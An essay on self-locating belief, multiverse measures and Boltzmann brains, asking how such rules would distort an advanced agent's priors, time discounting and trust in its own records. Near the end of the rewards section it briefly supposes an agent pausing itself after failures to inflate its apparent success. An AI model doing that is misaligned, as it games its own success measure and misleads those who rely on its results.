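# How self-locating uncertainty in a very large universe could distort an advanced agent's priors and decisions

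## Not knowing where you are in a large universe

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about which observer, place or time in the world is one's own. It can remain even when nothing else about the world is in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells a standard example from the philosopher John Perry, in which an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He may believe every sentence in both and still not know that he is Lingens or which aisle he is in.

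Several current cosmological theories describe a universe so large that it probably contains many observers with the same memories and experiences. Someone who knew the laws and entire history of such a universe would still have to work out which of those observers they were. A computer program faces a small version of the same question if it knows that someone can copy it.

### A coin that decides how many copies exist

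Suppose a technician tosses a fair coin to decide how many copies of a stored agent to start. If it lands heads, the technician starts one copy, in room 1. If it lands tails, the technician starts two, one in room 1 and one in room 2. The rooms look alike from inside, the copies begin with identical memories, and every copy knows the procedure. A copy wakes up and considers how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

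The copy could be in any of three situations: heads and room 1, tails and room 1, or tails and room 2. Philosophers call each of these a centred world, meaning a complete possible world plus a centre, which is one individual at one time in that world. *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty among centres in a single world from uncertainty among centres in different worlds. The copy has both kinds, because it doesn't know how the coin fell or, if the coin fell tails, which room it is in.

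Under the indifference principle, an agent gives equal probability to being each observer in the same subjective state within one world, so the two tails rooms are equally likely. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defended this restricted form of the principle and called the unrestricted form absurd. Nobody should think that being a brain in a vat in some other possible world is as likely as living an ordinary life merely because the two would feel the same. The restricted form is also disputed. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, explore giving deceived observers less probability than undeceived observers in the same world.

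Indifference leaves open how much probability heads should get. Two rules fill the gap, and both owe their names to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random draw from the actual observers in a chosen reference class. Let the class be the copies. On heads, every member of it wakes in ignorance of its room, and on tails every member does too. Waking in ignorance therefore favours neither outcome, and heads stays at 1/2. Each tails room gets 1/4.
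- The self-indication assumption (SIA): weight each possible world by the number of observers in it that you might be. Tails contains two and heads one, so the even odds of the coin become two to one for tails. Heads gets 1/3, and so does each tails room.

SSA and SIA also give different probabilities after new evidence. A prior is the probability a reasoner gives a hypothesis before considering some piece of evidence, and updating is revising it afterward. The standard method, Bayes' theorem, multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. In this case, the technician might tell the copy that it is in room 1, which was certain if the coin landed heads and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed tails. The probability of heads would then rise from 1/2 to 2/3 under SSA and from 1/3 to 1/2 under SIA.

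*Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's book on the subject, argues that the copy cannot stay at 1/2 throughout, even though the coin is fair and the copy seems to have learned nothing about how it fell. Learning that it was in room 2 would have proved tails and reduced the probability of heads to zero, so learning that it is in room 1 must raise that probability if the copy's probabilities are to cohere. Each rule therefore has an awkward consequence. An SSA reasoner who knows it is in room 1 favours heads on a coin it knows to be fair, while an SIA reasoner moves away from even odds on no evidence except that it exists. Bostrom rejected SIA, and other philosophers have since defended it as the less objectionable of the two.

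### Who belongs in the reference class

The SSA answer of 1/2 depends on a detail that is easy to miss, which is that the copies were the only members of the reference class. The general forms of the two rules are:

SSA: weight of a world = prior × (observers in my subjective state ÷ observers in my reference class)

SIA: weight of a world = prior × observers in my subjective state

If we add ten bystanders who exist however the coin falls, and count them in the reference class, then one observer in eleven is a newly woken copy on heads, and two in twelve are on tails. The SSA probability of heads drops from 1/2 to 6/17, or about 0.35. With a million bystanders it is almost exactly 1/3, the SIA answer. The two rules disagree clearly only in a nearly empty world, and in a crowded one much depends on whom the reasoner includes in the reference class.

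Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, showed how strange this dependence can get. In his case, adapted here to the copying coin, you know that you are in room 1, and if the coin fell tails, there is also something in room 2. Under SSA, the probability of heads is 2/3 if that something is a person but 1/2 if it is a stone, because a stone is not an observer and you could never have found yourself being one. Your estimate of a coin toss thus depends on the contents of a room you know you are not in. SIA gives 1/2 in both cases. Stones are easy to exclude, but Bostrom left the boundary open, and his borderline cases included chimpanzees, people who cannot follow the probabilistic reasoning, and superintelligent computers.

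Observers also last for different lengths of time, so most later work counts observer-moments, each of which is one observer at one time. *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of the same book, describes a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. At any moment he should give probability 2/3 to being in the first room, since two thirds of his moments occur there. The chapter also suggests measuring moments by amount of experience rather than clock time. On that proposal, a mind has more observer-moments per second on a faster computer than it would on a slower one, so processor speed affects the probabilities.

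Bostrom used observer-moments to avoid the awkward result of 2/3. If copies that know which room they are in belong to a different reference class from copies that don't, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after a copy learns its room. But the later probability no longer follows from the earlier one by Bayes' theorem, so an agent built this way would not update in the ordinary sense when it learned where it was.

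### Why observations need a rule of this kind

The fair coin's 1/2 is a third-person probability, one that a theory assigns to a state of the whole universe as if viewed from outside. A first-person probability is one that an observer should assign to its own future observations. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) argue in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* that theories of a very large universe supply only third-person probabilities, while every experiment tests first-person ones.

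Azhar and colleagues give an example with two possible universes, which have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The smaller one contains a single observer in your subjective state, meaning someone who believes everything you now believe about yourself and your surroundings. That observer will have a heart attack within a day. The larger one contains two such observers, one of whom will have a heart attack within a day. Azhar and colleagues weight each universe's probability by its number of matching observers, which gives 1/3 and 4/3. The observers who will have heart attacks account for 1 of the total 5/3, so you should assign a 60% probability to having one. Under the same theory, keeping the universes at 1/3 and 2/3 and dividing each probability equally among its observers would give about 67%.

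Their formula gives 1/3 for the copying coin. They still deny that they are committed to SIA, because they weight possible universes by observers only within a single theory and do not give a theory a higher prior for predicting more observers.

*Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002) explains most clearly why we need such a rule. Black holes emit radiation at random as they evaporate, and any object has a tiny probability of coming out, including a human brain in any possible state. With enough black holes, every possible human observation occurs somewhere. Random motion in a gas cloud could produce the same result. Bostrom calls a universe big and random enough for this to happen a Big World.

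Suppose two Big World theories differ on the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. It is about 2.7 kelvin in one theory, which is the value astronomers measure, and 3.1 kelvin in the other. On both theories, the probability that someone observes 2.7 kelvin is practically one, because even in the 3.1 universe some deluded or oddly placed observer gets that reading. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is equally probable on two theories cannot favour either, so the fact that someone observed 2.7 kelvin gives no reason to prefer the first theory to the second. The same is true of any other statement of the form "someone observed such and such".

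This problem is more serious than the familiar one that a determined theorist can reconcile any theory with any data, because here the rival theories give the data the same probability without any adjustments. The problem extends beyond cosmology, since the argument doesn't depend on what the theories are about. Bostrom also considered assuming that our observations are accurate, but this fails too, because random processes will also produce accurate observers, with working instruments and a small patch of surroundings to measure.

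Bostrom thought the conclusion was absurd and traced the error to how the evidence was described. Astronomers know that they themselves observed 2.7, not just that someone did. In the 2.7 universe, nearly everyone who makes the measurement competently gets that result, while in the 3.1 universe hardly anyone does. But turning those fractions into a probability for one's own reading requires a premise that no physical theory contains. Bostrom proposed SSA, "or something like it", as that premise.

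The temperature case does not decide between SSA and SIA. If the two universes contain equally many observers, both rules favour 2.7, and they give different results only when the totals differ. But I think the case does show that anyone who wants to learn from observation in a Big World needs some such rule.

Bostrom's repair depends on freak observers being a tiny minority, which is not true in every cosmological model. It also depends on the number of observers being finite. In eternal inflation, space keeps expanding and producing new regions without end, so the number of observers is infinite, and fractions of them have no definite value until someone chooses a way of counting.

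### Where the rule enters an agent

From here on, an advanced agent is a system with a prior over possible worlds, a rule for updating that prior on evidence, and a rule for choosing among actions. It need not be human or even alive. Azhar and colleagues count any physical entity that can record and use information as an observer.

A self-location rule can enter such an agent through the probabilities it assigns or through the way it turns beliefs and values into action. Elga separates the two with a story about Dr. Evil, who is safe in his moon base when he receives a truthful message that his enemies have made a duplicate of him, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. What Dr. Evil should do depends on how likely he should think it is that he is the duplicate, and on how his beliefs and values together should guide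 his action. Elga's paper is about the first question, but an agent's designer has to settle both.

The copying coin shows how the two interact. Suppose each copy must choose between a task that is useful only if the coin fell heads and one that is useful only if it fell tails, and that the copies all choose the same task because they are identical. An agent that compares actions by expected value multiplies the probability of each outcome by the weight it puts on that outcome. Heads and tails carry equal weight if the agent cares only about what the copy now choosing achieves, but tails carries double weight if it cares about what all the copies achieve, because two copies then do the task. The table gives the resulting influence of heads and tails on the choice.

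| Rule for beliefs | Weight on this copy's result only | Weight on all copies' results |
|---|---|---|
| SSA (copies only in the class) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 2 |
| SIA | 1 : 2 | 1 : 4 |

An SSA agent that counts every copy's results behaves exactly like an SIA agent that counts only its own, which is one reason bets on the coin have not settled which probability is right. An SIA agent that counts every copy's results weights by the number of copies twice, once in its probabilities and once in its values. A designer who inspected only the agent's beliefs, or only its values, would miss this double counting.

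Cosmologists who tried to write rules of this kind for very large universes found that natural-looking choices led to absurd predictions, such as that our memories are probably random fluctuations. Which of these failures would recur in an agent that reasons about copies of itself, considers simulations, or starts from a very general prior? Would any of the proposed remedies work as a design rule for such an agent?

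## Counting observers in an infinite universe

SSA and SIA both require a finite number of observers, but inflation, the leading theory of the universe's earliest moments, seems to imply that there are infinitely many.

Inflation is a period of very rapid, accelerating expansion. The energy of empty space drives it, and because expansion does not dilute that energy, the growth continues exponentially. A vacuum is a state that empty space can settle into. Each vacuum has its own energy and may have its own values for constants such as the masses of particles. Many vacua are unstable. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) compares their decay to boiling water, since a bubble of a different vacuum appears at a random place and expands into its surroundings. If the space between the bubbles grows faster than the bubbles consume it, inflation is eternal and new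 bubbles, or pocket universes, keep forming. On this account, we live in one of them.

Freivogel (2011) argues in *Making predictions in the multiverse* that eternal inflation is hard to avoid. It needs only one vacuum that decays more slowly than it expands, and some chance that the universe began with a region in that vacuum. String theory, a candidate for a unified theory of gravity and quantum mechanics, seems to allow many vacua, perhaps 10^500. No experiment has confirmed this picture, but physicists take it seriously partly because it could explain why the vacuum energy around us is so small. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated that a much larger value would have prevented galaxies from forming, so observers should expect to find themselves in the rare regions where it is small.

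In an eternally inflating universe, everything physically possible happens infinitely often. Infinitely many people win the lottery and infinitely many lose, so saying that winning is rare requires comparing two infinities. Cosmologists call a rule for making such comparisons a measure, and the search for the right one the measure problem.

### Why the order of counting matters

Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, illustrate the difficulty with whole numbers. In the usual order (1, 2, 3, 4, ...), the share of even numbers among the first N approaches 1/2 as N grows. If we instead list two odd numbers before each even number (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ...), every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers approaches 1/3. Both lists have the same members, so the members alone don't determine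 which share is correct.

Most people would accept the usual order of the whole numbers as the natural one, but events in spacetime have no such order, because relativity provides no universal clock for determining which of two distant events came first. Cosmologists therefore have to choose a definition of time that covers all the pockets. They usually then count the events of each kind before some cutoff time, take the ratio of the counts, and see what it approaches as the cutoff moves towards infinity.

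### The proper-time cutoff and the youngness paradox

The most obvious choice is the time that an ordinary clock would show. Imagine scattering clocks over a finite patch of inflating space, setting them all to zero and letting them drift freely. The time of any later event is the reading on the clock that passes through it, which physicists call proper time. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, define the relative probability of two observations O1 and O2 as

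p(O1) / p(O2) = lim N1(t) / N2(t) as t → ∞

where N1(t) and N2(t) are the numbers of times each observation occurs before the clocks read t. The rule is simple, and its results do not depend on the patch where the clocks started, because later growth swamps whatever was there at the beginning.

It also makes a disastrous prediction. The vacuum that expands fastest sets the pace for the whole universe. If lengths in that vacuum grow as exp(Ht), volumes grow as exp(3Ht), and so does the number of pockets like ours that have formed by time t. Now consider observers who live at age τ, measured from the beginning of their own pocket. They fall before the cutoff only if their pocket formed by time t − τ, so their number is proportional to

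f(τ) × exp(3H(t − τ))

where f(τ) is the rate at which a single pocket produces observers at age τ. The cutoff time t cancels when we take ratios, which leaves

p(τ) ∝ f(τ) × exp(−3Hτ)

The first factor changes over billions of years, while the second changes over a time of about 1/H, which in string theory may be close to the Planck time, roughly 5 × 10^−44 seconds. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang compared observers at 13.7 billion years, then the accepted age of our universe, with observers at 13 billion years. The gap of 0.7 billion years is about 4 × 10^59 Planck times, so the younger observers outnumber the older by a factor of about exp(10^60). This dominance of younger observers, called the youngness paradox, is too large for any plausible difference in f(τ) to offset.

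Even observers one minute younger than us would vastly outnumber us. The most common observers would be Boltzmann babies, the 2007 paper's term for observers that arise by a freak fluctuation in the hot early universe.

Nobody observes the age of the universe directly, so Bousso, Freivogel and Yang also worked out what the proper-time cutoff predicts for the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, which cools as the universe ages. They counted only observers who live when the universe is at least 10 billion years old. Under the rule, nearly all of these observers live almost exactly at 10 billion years, when the average temperature is about 3.3 kelvin. Temperatures vary from place to place by only about one part in 100,000, so the measured 2.7 kelvin is roughly 25,000 standard deviations from the prediction. Including earlier observers makes the conflict worse. The proper-time cutoff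 is the kind of rule Bostrom called for, but it predicts the wrong temperature in his own example.

Andrei Linde, one of the founders of inflationary theory, suggested multiplying the probability of each observation by exp(3HΔt), where Δt is the time the observation takes to occur. This would offset the lower weight that exponential growth gives to later observers. But the correction needs a definition of Δt, and none of those that Bousso, Freivogel and Yang tried was satisfactory.

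- Let Δt be the age at which the average background temperature equals the observed one. Unusually cold spots in a young universe then receive a huge bonus that they did not have to wait for, and the rule predicts the lowest possible temperature.
- Let Δt be the time at which the universe should have produced its first observation of that kind. The first result of "spin up or spin down" arrives sooner than the first "spin up", so the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to more than the probability of getting one or the other.
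- Let Δt be the time since the observer's pocket formed. This removes the bias towards youth. But it also puts no limit on late observers, and Boltzmann brains (short-lived observers formed by random fluctuation, whose memories record no real past) go on forming forever and outnumber everyone else.

### The scale-factor cutoff

Under the proper-time cutoff, a year in our pocket gives the fastest vacuum a year in which to grow, and its volume increases by an unimaginable factor. The scale-factor cutoff uses a different clock. Its time t is the logarithm of the factor a by which the space around the clock has expanded:

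t = ln a, or equivalently dt = H dτ

Here H is the local rate of expansion and τ is proper time. One unit of t passes whenever lengths grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. Every expanding region therefore grows in volume by a factor of e³ per unit of t, whether that takes 10^−43 seconds or ten billion years, so a fast-expanding vacuum no longer outgrows a slow one over the same interval of t.

We can repeat the comparison between 13 and 13.7 billion years with this clock. Distances in our pocket grow by about 5% over that period, so t advances by 0.05. Volume elsewhere grows by a factor of exp(3 × 0.05), or about 1.16, instead of exp(10^60). De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, point out that even this small bias cancels for things that form at a fixed density per unit of physical volume, because our own pocket has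 also grown by 16% and so contains 16% more of them.

The same cancellation decides whether Boltzmann brains take over. Suppose brains form in some vacuum at a rate b and the vacuum decays at a rate k, both measured per unit of scale-factor time in a region of standard size. After a time t, a pocket of this vacuum has grown by a factor of exp(3t), and a fraction exp(−kt) of it has not yet decayed. The cutoff reduces the weight of events that come a time t after the pocket formed by a factor very close to exp(−3t), which cancels the growth. Adding up over all later times gives a total of b/k for each newly formed region. Ordinary observers appear only in the early life of a pocket, and their number per region is tiny or huge only by everyday standards, not by the standards of these rates. The ratio of brains to ordinary observers is therefore roughly b/k, and the condition for avoiding Boltzmann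 brains is

k ≫ b, for every vacuum in which brains can form

In other words, each vacuum must decay faster than it makes Boltzmann brains. This requirement is much weaker than earlier work had suggested. Don Page had concluded, without a multiverse measure, that our vacuum would have to decay within about 20 billion years. Freivogel estimates that the expected wait for a fluctuation that reproduces the Earth in its present state is about 10^10 years multiplied by exp(10^92), so a vacuum could last for an extremely long time and still meet the requirement.

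But every vacuum has to meet this condition, and there may be 10^500 of them. A single exception could produce enough brains to outnumber all the ordinary observers in the multiverse. The condition is also stricter for the longest-lived vacuum, which fills almost all the volume. Other vacua come from it only through very rare jumps to higher energy, so De Simone and colleagues require it to make brains more slowly than those jumps occur. They think this probably means it must make none at all. Nobody knows whether the vacua of string theory satisfy these conditions.

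One defect of the scale-factor clock is that it almost stops inside a galaxy, where space has stopped expanding. De Simone and colleagues discuss several ways of averaging over larger regions, none of them clearly better than the others. Freivogel thought it "just seems wrong" for predictions to depend on how freely drifting clocks would move around our galaxy.

### The alarm-clock paradox

Every cutoff of this kind leads to the same puzzle, and the choice of clock changes only the size of the effect. Guth and Vanchurin raised the puzzle in discussions with other cosmologists, and it is now named after them.

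An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two subjects will take a short nap and which a long one. Neither subject sees the result. On waking, neither knows how long they slept, so each would naturally assign a probability of 1/2 to having taken the short nap.

Now suppose that experiments like this take place throughout an eternally inflating universe, and that the number started grows at a rate g. A short nap ends before the cutoff if the experiment began at least one short nap before the cutoff, and a long nap ends in time only if the experiment began at least one long nap before. Because the number of experiments is growing, many more meet the first condition. The ratio of short-nap awakenings to long-nap awakenings is

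Z = exp(g × difference between the naps)

and the probability that the nap was short is Z/(Z + 1). If the naps differ by 3/g, then Z = e³, or about 20, and about 95% of the subjects who wake before the cutoff had the short nap. Moving the cutoff to a later time does not change this percentage.

If the subjects go back to sleep without learning anything, and then all wake at the same time, just after the long nap would have ended, equal numbers of short and long nappers reach that second awakening before the cutoff. The probability of having taken the short nap therefore returns to 50%. A subject who follows the measure knows in advance that their credence will go from 50% to 95% and back to 50%.

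The effect is far too small to notice in everyday life if the scale-factor cutoff is correct. At today's rate of expansion, naps that differed by an hour would give a Z only about 2 parts in 100 trillion above 1, and a Z of 20 would need naps that differed by some 14 billion years. The puzzle is what, in principle, a subject could learn by waking up that would justify any change at all.

### Does time end at the cutoff?

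Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) answer in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* that the subject learns that time has not ended. On their reading, the cutoff is a real boundary that some sleepers reach before the alarm rings. Sleepers with a long nap are more likely to reach it, so waking up is evidence for a short nap, and Bayes' theorem gives the short nap a probability of exactly Z/(Z + 1). By the second awakening, everyone has had to survive for the same length of time, so the probability returns to 1/2.

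Bousso and colleagues defend this reading with two imaginary civilisations. In both, the population grows exponentially, and everyone is born with a watch that reads one o'clock and, unless killed earlier, dies just after it reads two. The first civilisation eventually stops having children, but everyone already born lives to see two o'clock. A comet destroys the second while it is still growing, so many of its members see only one o'clock. Records that ended before either event would be identical. Both would include people who had seen one o'clock but not yet two, and we would need the complete history to know whether those people survived to see two. Bousso and colleagues argue that eternal inflation has no complete history. They reason that ratios in the full multiverse are undefined, which is why cosmologists imposed a cutoff, so the region before the cutoff is all there is.

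The exponential growth that produces the paradox also prevents an observer from telling how close the cutoff is, so the chance of reaching it in the next billion years is about the same at any time. The 2010 paper estimates the time left under several measures. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the expected time left is about 5 billion years, with a 50% chance that time ends within 3.3 billion. The causal patch measure, which counts only events that could send a signal to the end of a single path through spacetime, gives an expected time of 5.3 billion years and a 50% chance that time ends within 3.7 billion. Under the proper-time cutoff, time would almost certainly end within the next second, which is another form of the youngness paradox.

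Guth and Vanchurin accept the 95% but reject the conclusion that time will end. They first consider a version without sleepers, in which the experimenter writes two reports after each toss, one for heads and one for tails, and always posts the heads report earlier. Heads and tails reports exist in equal numbers. But if the number of experiments is growing, a clerk who received every report in the multiverse would at any moment be receiving Z times as many heads reports as tails reports. If we number the reports in the order of writing, with odd numbers for heads, the clerk might receive 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on. This is the same reordered list of whole numbers as before, and two thirds of its entries are heads even though every heads report is paired with a tails report. Every report eventually arrives, so the imbalance comes only from the delay, which Guth and Vanchurin call time-delay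 bias. A sleeper who wakes up is like someone holding one of these reports, and can use the same ratio.

They make a similar point about the observers whom the cutoff interrupts. For any N, half of the whole numbers up to N are too large to double without going past N. This doesn't mean that half of all whole numbers cannot be doubled, because N is only a step in a calculation.

The disagreement is about whether the infinite multiverse is well defined before anyone chooses a measure. Guth and Vanchurin argue that it is. They describe a model in which space is a growing grid of points and a fixed rule gives the probabilities for each step from the step before, so the model is as well defined as the whole numbers. This seems to answer the claim that there is nothing beyond the cutoff, but it does not explain why a sleeper should treat the clerk's ratio as a probability. Guth and Vanchurin say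 they are not arguing that the sleeper should, and they show only that doing so is consistent. They also concede that their opponents have an advantage if time really ends, because the number of events is then finite and there is an obvious reason to count them.

Each reading therefore has a serious drawback. The end of time preserves ordinary updating but requires a catastrophe for which nobody has proposed a general physical mechanism. Time-delay bias avoids the catastrophe but requires a reasoner to move from 50% to 95% without learning anything. According to Bousso and colleagues, someone who rejects their conclusion could deny that inflation is eternal, that a purely geometric cutoff defines probabilities, or that probabilities are relative frequencies within the region the cutoff marks out. A cutoff could, for example, bend around every sleeper so that each nap finishes, but it would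 then depend on what the universe contains as well as on its shape, and nobody has written down a precise rule for such a cutoff.

### Choosing a measure by elimination

Ideally, a theory of quantum gravity would tell us which measure is correct. Without one, Bousso, Freivogel and Yang proposed in 2007 to treat measures like any other scientific hypothesis. A measure should be simple, general and well defined, and researchers should discard it if its predictions conflict with observation. The table shows how some of the main proposals had fared by 2011, according to Freivogel and to De Simone and colleagues.

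| Measure | What it counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proper time | Events before a given clock reading | Youngness paradox |
| Pocket-based | Events in equal samples of each kind of pocket | Boltzmann brains seem to dominate |
| Stationary | Events timed from when each process reaches steady growth | Favours extreme values for the strength of gravity and for early variations in density |
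| Causal patch | Events that can signal to the end of one path | Depends on how the universe began |
| Scale factor | Events before a given amount of expansion | Ambiguous where expansion has stopped |

Cosmologists narrowed the field further when they found that some of these rules are equivalent. If the path starts in the longest-lived vacuum with positive energy, the causal patch gives the same probabilities as a cutoff based on another clock, light-cone time. Freivogel concluded that only the light-cone time and scale factor proposals remained.

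Comparing candidate rules with observation clearly eliminates the worst ones. The proper-time cutoff, which had looked like the natural choice, was wrong by a factor of exp(10^60), an error that no adjustment to the astronomy could repair. It is less clear how much survival counts in a rule's favor, because researchers have tested only the few rules that anyone has written down, and only against what can be seen from one planet. Whether the two surviving rules avoid Boltzmann brains depends on decay rates that nobody can yet calculate for all the vacua. Both also tend to predict that we should see a negative vacuum energy. The measured value is positive, but Freivogel thought the theory too uncertain for this to count as a clear conflict.

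Observation also cannot settle some of the most important questions. Two measures can agree on everything astronomers have seen and still disagree about what comes next. At least under the light-cone and causal-patch cutoffs, no one could watch time end for something else, because the observer would reach the boundary first. The only available evidence is that time has not ended so far, which rules out the proper-time cutoff but is weak evidence about a cutoff expected billions of years from now.

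The method also relies on the researcher being able to drop a measure that fails. An agent whose prior fixed the proper-time cutoff as its measure could not do this. When it measured 2.7 kelvin, it would have to shift probability to its remaining explanations, such as a faulty thermometer. To learn as the cosmologists did, an agent would need to include several measures among its hypotheses and lower the probability of those that predicted badly.

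The measure problem is still open in 2026. Janssen's introduction, published in June of that year from a 2024 talk, describes it as unsolved.

### Early and late rewards

Suppose an agent's prior includes a cutoff, and the agent can choose between a reward of size A after a short delay and a reward of size B after a long one. None of these cosmologists works out which it would choose. The derivation below extends their results, although an important part of it comes from a theorem about bets in Guth and Vanchurin's paper.

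Let agents throughout the multiverse receive this offer, with the number of offers growing at a rate g, and let them all choose alike. A reward that arrives after a delay d falls before the cutoff only if the agent received the offer at least d earlier, so the number of such rewards is proportional to exp(−gd). If the agents maximise the total reward that falls before the cutoff, they should wait only if

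B/A > exp(g × extra delay)

This is ordinary exponential discounting at the rate g. If the extra delay is 3/g, the later reward must be more than 20 times as large. Similarly, under the theorem, the break-even odds for a bet whose payment date depends on the outcome can be found by assuming an interest rate equal to the expansion rate of the multiverse.

Whether an agent should behave this way depends on whether time can end, which is disputed. If it can, exp(−gd) is the probability that the agent will still exist when the reward arrives. Even an agent that cared equally about every moment of its future would then prefer the early reward, for the same reason that a person with a fatal illness might.

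If time does not end, both rewards are certain to arrive, and an agent that cares about its own future should take the larger one. Guth and Vanchurin say similarly that the cutoff does not affect a person's chance of being alive at 90, and they leave the question of deferred gratification to psychologists and sociologists. On this reading, the agent discounts later rewards only if its designer has told it to maximise a total or an average over the multiverse.

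The size of the effect depends on the measure. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the discount rate g is about 0.2 per billion years, so a reward that comes a thousand years later needs to be only 2 parts in 10 million larger to be worth as much. Under the proper-time cutoff, a reward that comes one second later would have to be larger by a factor of more than exp(10^43), and an agent that accepted this would care only about the present instant. A designer could also apply the discount twice by mistake, once as a probability of survival and once by counting only rewards that fall before the cutoff. A reward that comes 3/g later would then have to be about 400 times as large.

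An agent that used the waking odds without believing that time can end would lose money betting on the coin. When Z is 20, it should accept a bet that pays it $1.10 on waking from a short nap and costs it $20 on waking from a long one. The coin is fair, so over many rounds the agent wins about half the time and loses an average of about $9.45 per round. The total for all agents before the cutoff is still positive, because at any moment many more agents have just won than have just lost. Guth and Vanchurin describe an imaginary multiversal bank that stays solvent in the same way, and remark that on Earth it would be a Ponzi scheme. If time can end, the bet is reasonable, because the agents who survive many rounds will mostly have had short naps.

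An agent might also try to exploit the waking odds. Guth and Vanchurin imagine a physicist who hopes an experiment will find a particular mass for the Higgs particle. The physicist goes to sleep and asks a friend to wake them soon after a welcome result but much later after an unwelcome one. On waking, the physicist should give odds of Z to 1 that the result was the welcome one. The trick doesn't change the particle's mass. At any given clock time after the longer nap ends, the physicist is equally likely to be living with either result. The odds look better only because the cutoff gives so much weight to the first hour, when anyone with bad news is still asleep. An agent that tried to maximise its probability of having succeeded, as judged on waking, would have a reason to pause itself after every failure.

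## Boltzmann brains and whether an agent can trust its memories

Boltzmann brains are observers that form by chance and have false memories. Some cutoffs for eternal inflation keep them rare, but they are a problem even without a multiverse. Applied to our universe alone, the standard model of cosmology seems to predict far more Boltzmann brains than people. An agent that accepts the model therefore has a reason to distrust the memories and records that led it to do so.

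### How fluctuations come to outnumber people

In the 1890s Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe is in equilibrium, the featureless state that an undisturbed gas settles into, and that our region is a rare random departure from that state. Such departures lower the entropy, a measure of disorder. The probability of a drop of size ΔS is proportional to exp(−ΔS), so small departures are far more common than large ones. Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that we should then see only as much order as observers need, but we see far more. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, recounts how later physicists extended the objection. A single brain needs less order than a planet, so most observers in Boltzmann's universe would be lone brains.

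Physicists now trace the order around us to the Big Bang, but similar fluctuations may lie in our future. Carroll gives two conditions under which they cause trouble:

- The universe lasts forever, or at least much longer than 10^(10^66) years.
- It undergoes random fluctuations that could create conscious observers.

The standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, arguably meets both. Λ is the cosmological constant, the unchanging energy of empty space, and CDM stands for cold dark matter. In this model, the expansion of space keeps accelerating until almost nothing is left in any region, a state physicists call de Sitter space. Every observer there has a horizon from beyond which no signal can reach them, and quantum theory implies that this horizon gives off heat at about 10^−30 kelvin. Such a universe resembles a box of gas that stays at a fixed temperature forever.

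Carroll estimates how often brains form in it. Making a brain of mass M uses up energy from the surrounding radiation and lowers the entropy by about M/T, where T is the temperature in matching units. A brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, which gives a ΔS of about 10^66 and therefore

rate ≈ exp(−10^66)

Whether this rate is per second or per billion years hardly matters, because the conversion changes the exponent by only about 38. A universe that ended today would contain practically no Boltzmann brains, but one of the same size that lasted exp(10^122) seconds would contain about exp(10^122) of them, because subtracting 10^66 from 10^122 makes almost no difference. Either universe would contain between 10^11 and 10^124 ordinary observers, meaning those who evolved in the aftermath of the Big Bang or descend from others who did. The lower figure is roughly the number of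 people who have ever lived. The upper figure allows for vast numbers of simulated people and is still negligible compared with exp(10^122).

Boltzmann brains' memories are worthless as evidence of the past because a random fluctuation can produce a record of an event without the event. A photograph of a birthday party is normally good evidence that the party happened. But a fluctuation that produced both the photograph and the party would have to be much larger, and therefore much rarer, than one that produced only the photograph. The same is true of an agent's log files and the events they record.

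### Which fluctuations count

Some physicists doubt that these brains would form at all. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) objects that the usual argument counts possible states but ignores how matter behaves. Including gravity in the count makes brains much more likely to arise in star systems than as fluctuations in a smooth early universe. But the numbers above are for the nearly empty space of the far future, where no star systems remain.

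Carroll raised a different doubt with Boddy and Pollack, arguing that the quantum state of empty de Sitter space does not change with time, so nothing happens in it and no brain ever forms. This argument depends on a disputed view of what it means for something to happen in an unchanging quantum state. It also requires the universe to settle fully into that state, which would be impossible if the universe had only a finite number of independent quantum states, as some theorists of quantum gravity believe.

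There may also be far more Boltzmann brains than Carroll estimates. Quantum theory describes any region of a vacuum as a combination of many possible contents, one of which is a brain thinking your present thoughts. Davenport and Olum (2010), in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, ask whether such vacuum fluctuations are observers. For a one-kilogram brain, they compare the following probabilities.

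| How the brain arises | Probability |
|---|---|
| From the heat of de Sitter space, after which it can persist | exp(−10^69) |
| As a vacuum fluctuation lasting a tenth of a second, long enough for one thought | exp(−10^50) |

If vacuum brains count, they outnumber the other Boltzmann brains by a factor of about exp(10^69), and a cutoff has to suppress far more brains. They would also arise in a universe whose dark energy decayed completely, so replacing ΛCDM might not eliminate them.

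The main reason to ignore vacuum brains is that they leave no trace. The vacuum as a whole never changes, and a brain within it cannot send a signal or affect anything. But a person in a perfectly sealed box could not affect anything outside the box either, and we would still count that person. Davenport and Olum also point out that one of these brains could be thinking "I think, therefore I am", and that leaving that brain out of the count amounts to telling it that it is wrong.

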